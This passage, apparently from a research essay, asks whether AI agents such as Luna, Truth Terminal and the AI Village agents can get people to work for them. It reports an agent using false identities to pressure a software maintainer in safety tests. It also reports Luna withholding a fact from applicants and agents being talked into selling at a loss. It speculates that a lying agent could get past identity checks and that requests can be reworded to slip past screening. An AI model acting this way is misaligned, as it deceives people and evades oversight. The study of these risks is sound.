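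The staff are the people most likely to have shown commitment, since some worked under Luna for months. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), one called it "the easiest job I've ever had". Luna rarely complained about lateness and the wages were safe, so staying took little loyalty. The Stockholm baristas displayed their manager's mistakes to customers and kept working. People can evidently work for a machine they find ridiculous, as many do for human bosses, but this doesn't show whether they would make sacrifices for it.

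The work also continued when the model changed. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, according to Andon Labs, and on Claude Fable 5 in July. Within about four months, the staff dealt with three models that shared a name, a shop and a set of records. In ordinary paid work, people may care far more about whether their wages keep coming than whether the model stays the same.

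### The agents and the six human actors

The table applies the factors from the six human cases to these four.

| Factor | Truth Terminal | AI Village | Andon Market | RentAHuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product that strangers could check | Partly: its posts | Partly: a story and a website | Partly: a real shop | No |
| A lasting name with a key or track record | Yes: one account | Partly: a small following | Little when it hired | Little: one account used three names |
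| Escrow or shared income | Partly: people could hold the token | No | No: wages | Yes, but requesters could avoid paying |
| A community that already wanted it | Yes: crypto traders | Yes: people who follow AI | Yes: job seekers | Yes: people seeking paid tasks |
| Named or embodied intermediaries | Yes: its developer | Yes: organisers and a volunteer | Yes: Andon Labs and the staff | Yes: the platform |
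| Helpers assumed that a human was there | No | No | Partly: some applicants | Unclear |

The agents differ most from the human actors in the last row. At least two of the four won some help while openly artificial, so people don't have to believe they are dealing with a human to give small gifts or an afternoon of their time. In the bargaining experiments, too, people made deals with partners labelled as AI, though on worse terms.

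Intermediaries appear in every column, and five of the six humans had them too. But the humans had to win their intermediaries' help, while the agents started with theirs in place. Malmi chose to help Nakamoto after reading about the project, whereas Ayrey built Truth Terminal and Andon Labs set up Luna. Schiavo is the closest equivalent to Malmi, but she hosted only one event.

Escrow on RentAHuman gives workers little protection when a requester can get the work done before accepting anybody. Silk Road's operator had a business to protect and an interest in making sellers deliver. A requester that can change its display name at will has much less to lose, and a worker with an unpaid $1 claim is unlikely to pursue it.

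None of the four agents tried anything like Jia Tan's approach. In UK AI Security Institute tests, however, an agent used false identities to press a software maintainer, who refused. We can infer little from one refusal about how often such pressure would work, especially since Jia Tan had been sending Collin useful changes for months before the invented users began to complain.

### What more capable agents might change

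Many of the failures look like problems of skill. The 2025 AI Village agents believed things they had made up and couldn't recognise traffic lights in a picture. About a year later, Luna was interviewing applicants and dealing with contractors. Some of that improvement came from Luna's sponsor, Andon Labs, which gave it a phone line and a card that the AI Village agents lacked. But an agent in 2026 seems to have been well able to find staff, whereas the 2025 agents had failed even to contact a few venues.

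Luna's supervision of people improved less. In July, after the dismissal, an employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, running on the newer Fable 5, recorded "no issue". Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal with seven leading models and said most would have made the same decision. A manager that acts only when somebody prompts it can't run a long project by itself.

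Agents may also stay easy to exploit. In an earlier Andon Labs experiment at Anthropic's office, staff persuaded an agent to sell tungsten cubes at a loss, and Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent running another vending machine to give away its stock. The Next Web reports that in a second phase at Anthropic, with a better model and tools, revenue improved and the loss-making weeks mostly ended. Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and impostors. This resembles the laboratory finding that people take advantage of machines that are always kind. A more skilled agent might avoid this by being firmer.

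Other obstacles have little to do with skill. However skilled an agent is, it can't get past a website's demand for an identity document unless it lies or borrows somebody's documents. The Claude models hesitated even to tick a box saying they were not robots. Luna was less strict and left out a fact it expected would put people off. An agent willing to lie as freely as Jia Tan or the Telegram handlers could get past more of these barriers, but we can't learn how far it would get from cases in which agents behaved fairly honestly.

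Plenty of people already seem willing to do paid one-off tasks. At the median price on RentAHuman, the $61,186 that Luna had left after five months would pay for more than 2,400 tasks. The typical offer attracted 29 applicants, and most applicants apparently got nothing, so the platform was short of requesters who followed through. A more reliable agent could fix that by choosing a worker, checking the result and paying. It would also have to avoid the platform's safeguards, but in February there were almost none. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 51 abusive offers and only one harmless offer, but they acknowledge that a careful poster could reword a request to get through.

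Unpaid help could become harder to get as agents improve. People enjoyed taking part in Truth Terminal and the AI Village partly because they were new. When thousands of competent agents ask for donations and volunteers, each request will be less interesting and people may be more suspicious. But people who have had several good experiences with agents may trust the next one more readily.

For the other kinds of help, there is hardly any evidence to extrapolate from. Luna's staff did months of joint work, but a company guaranteed their pay. Some people on RentAHuman applied for jobs that could have got them into legal trouble, though the clients in the clearest examples were probably human. Truth Terminal's followers may have liked it, but none is known to have given up something important for it. To test whether an agent could win such help on its own, its sponsor would have to stop paying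 people and step back, then see whether they kept working for the agent. None of these sponsors has tried that.
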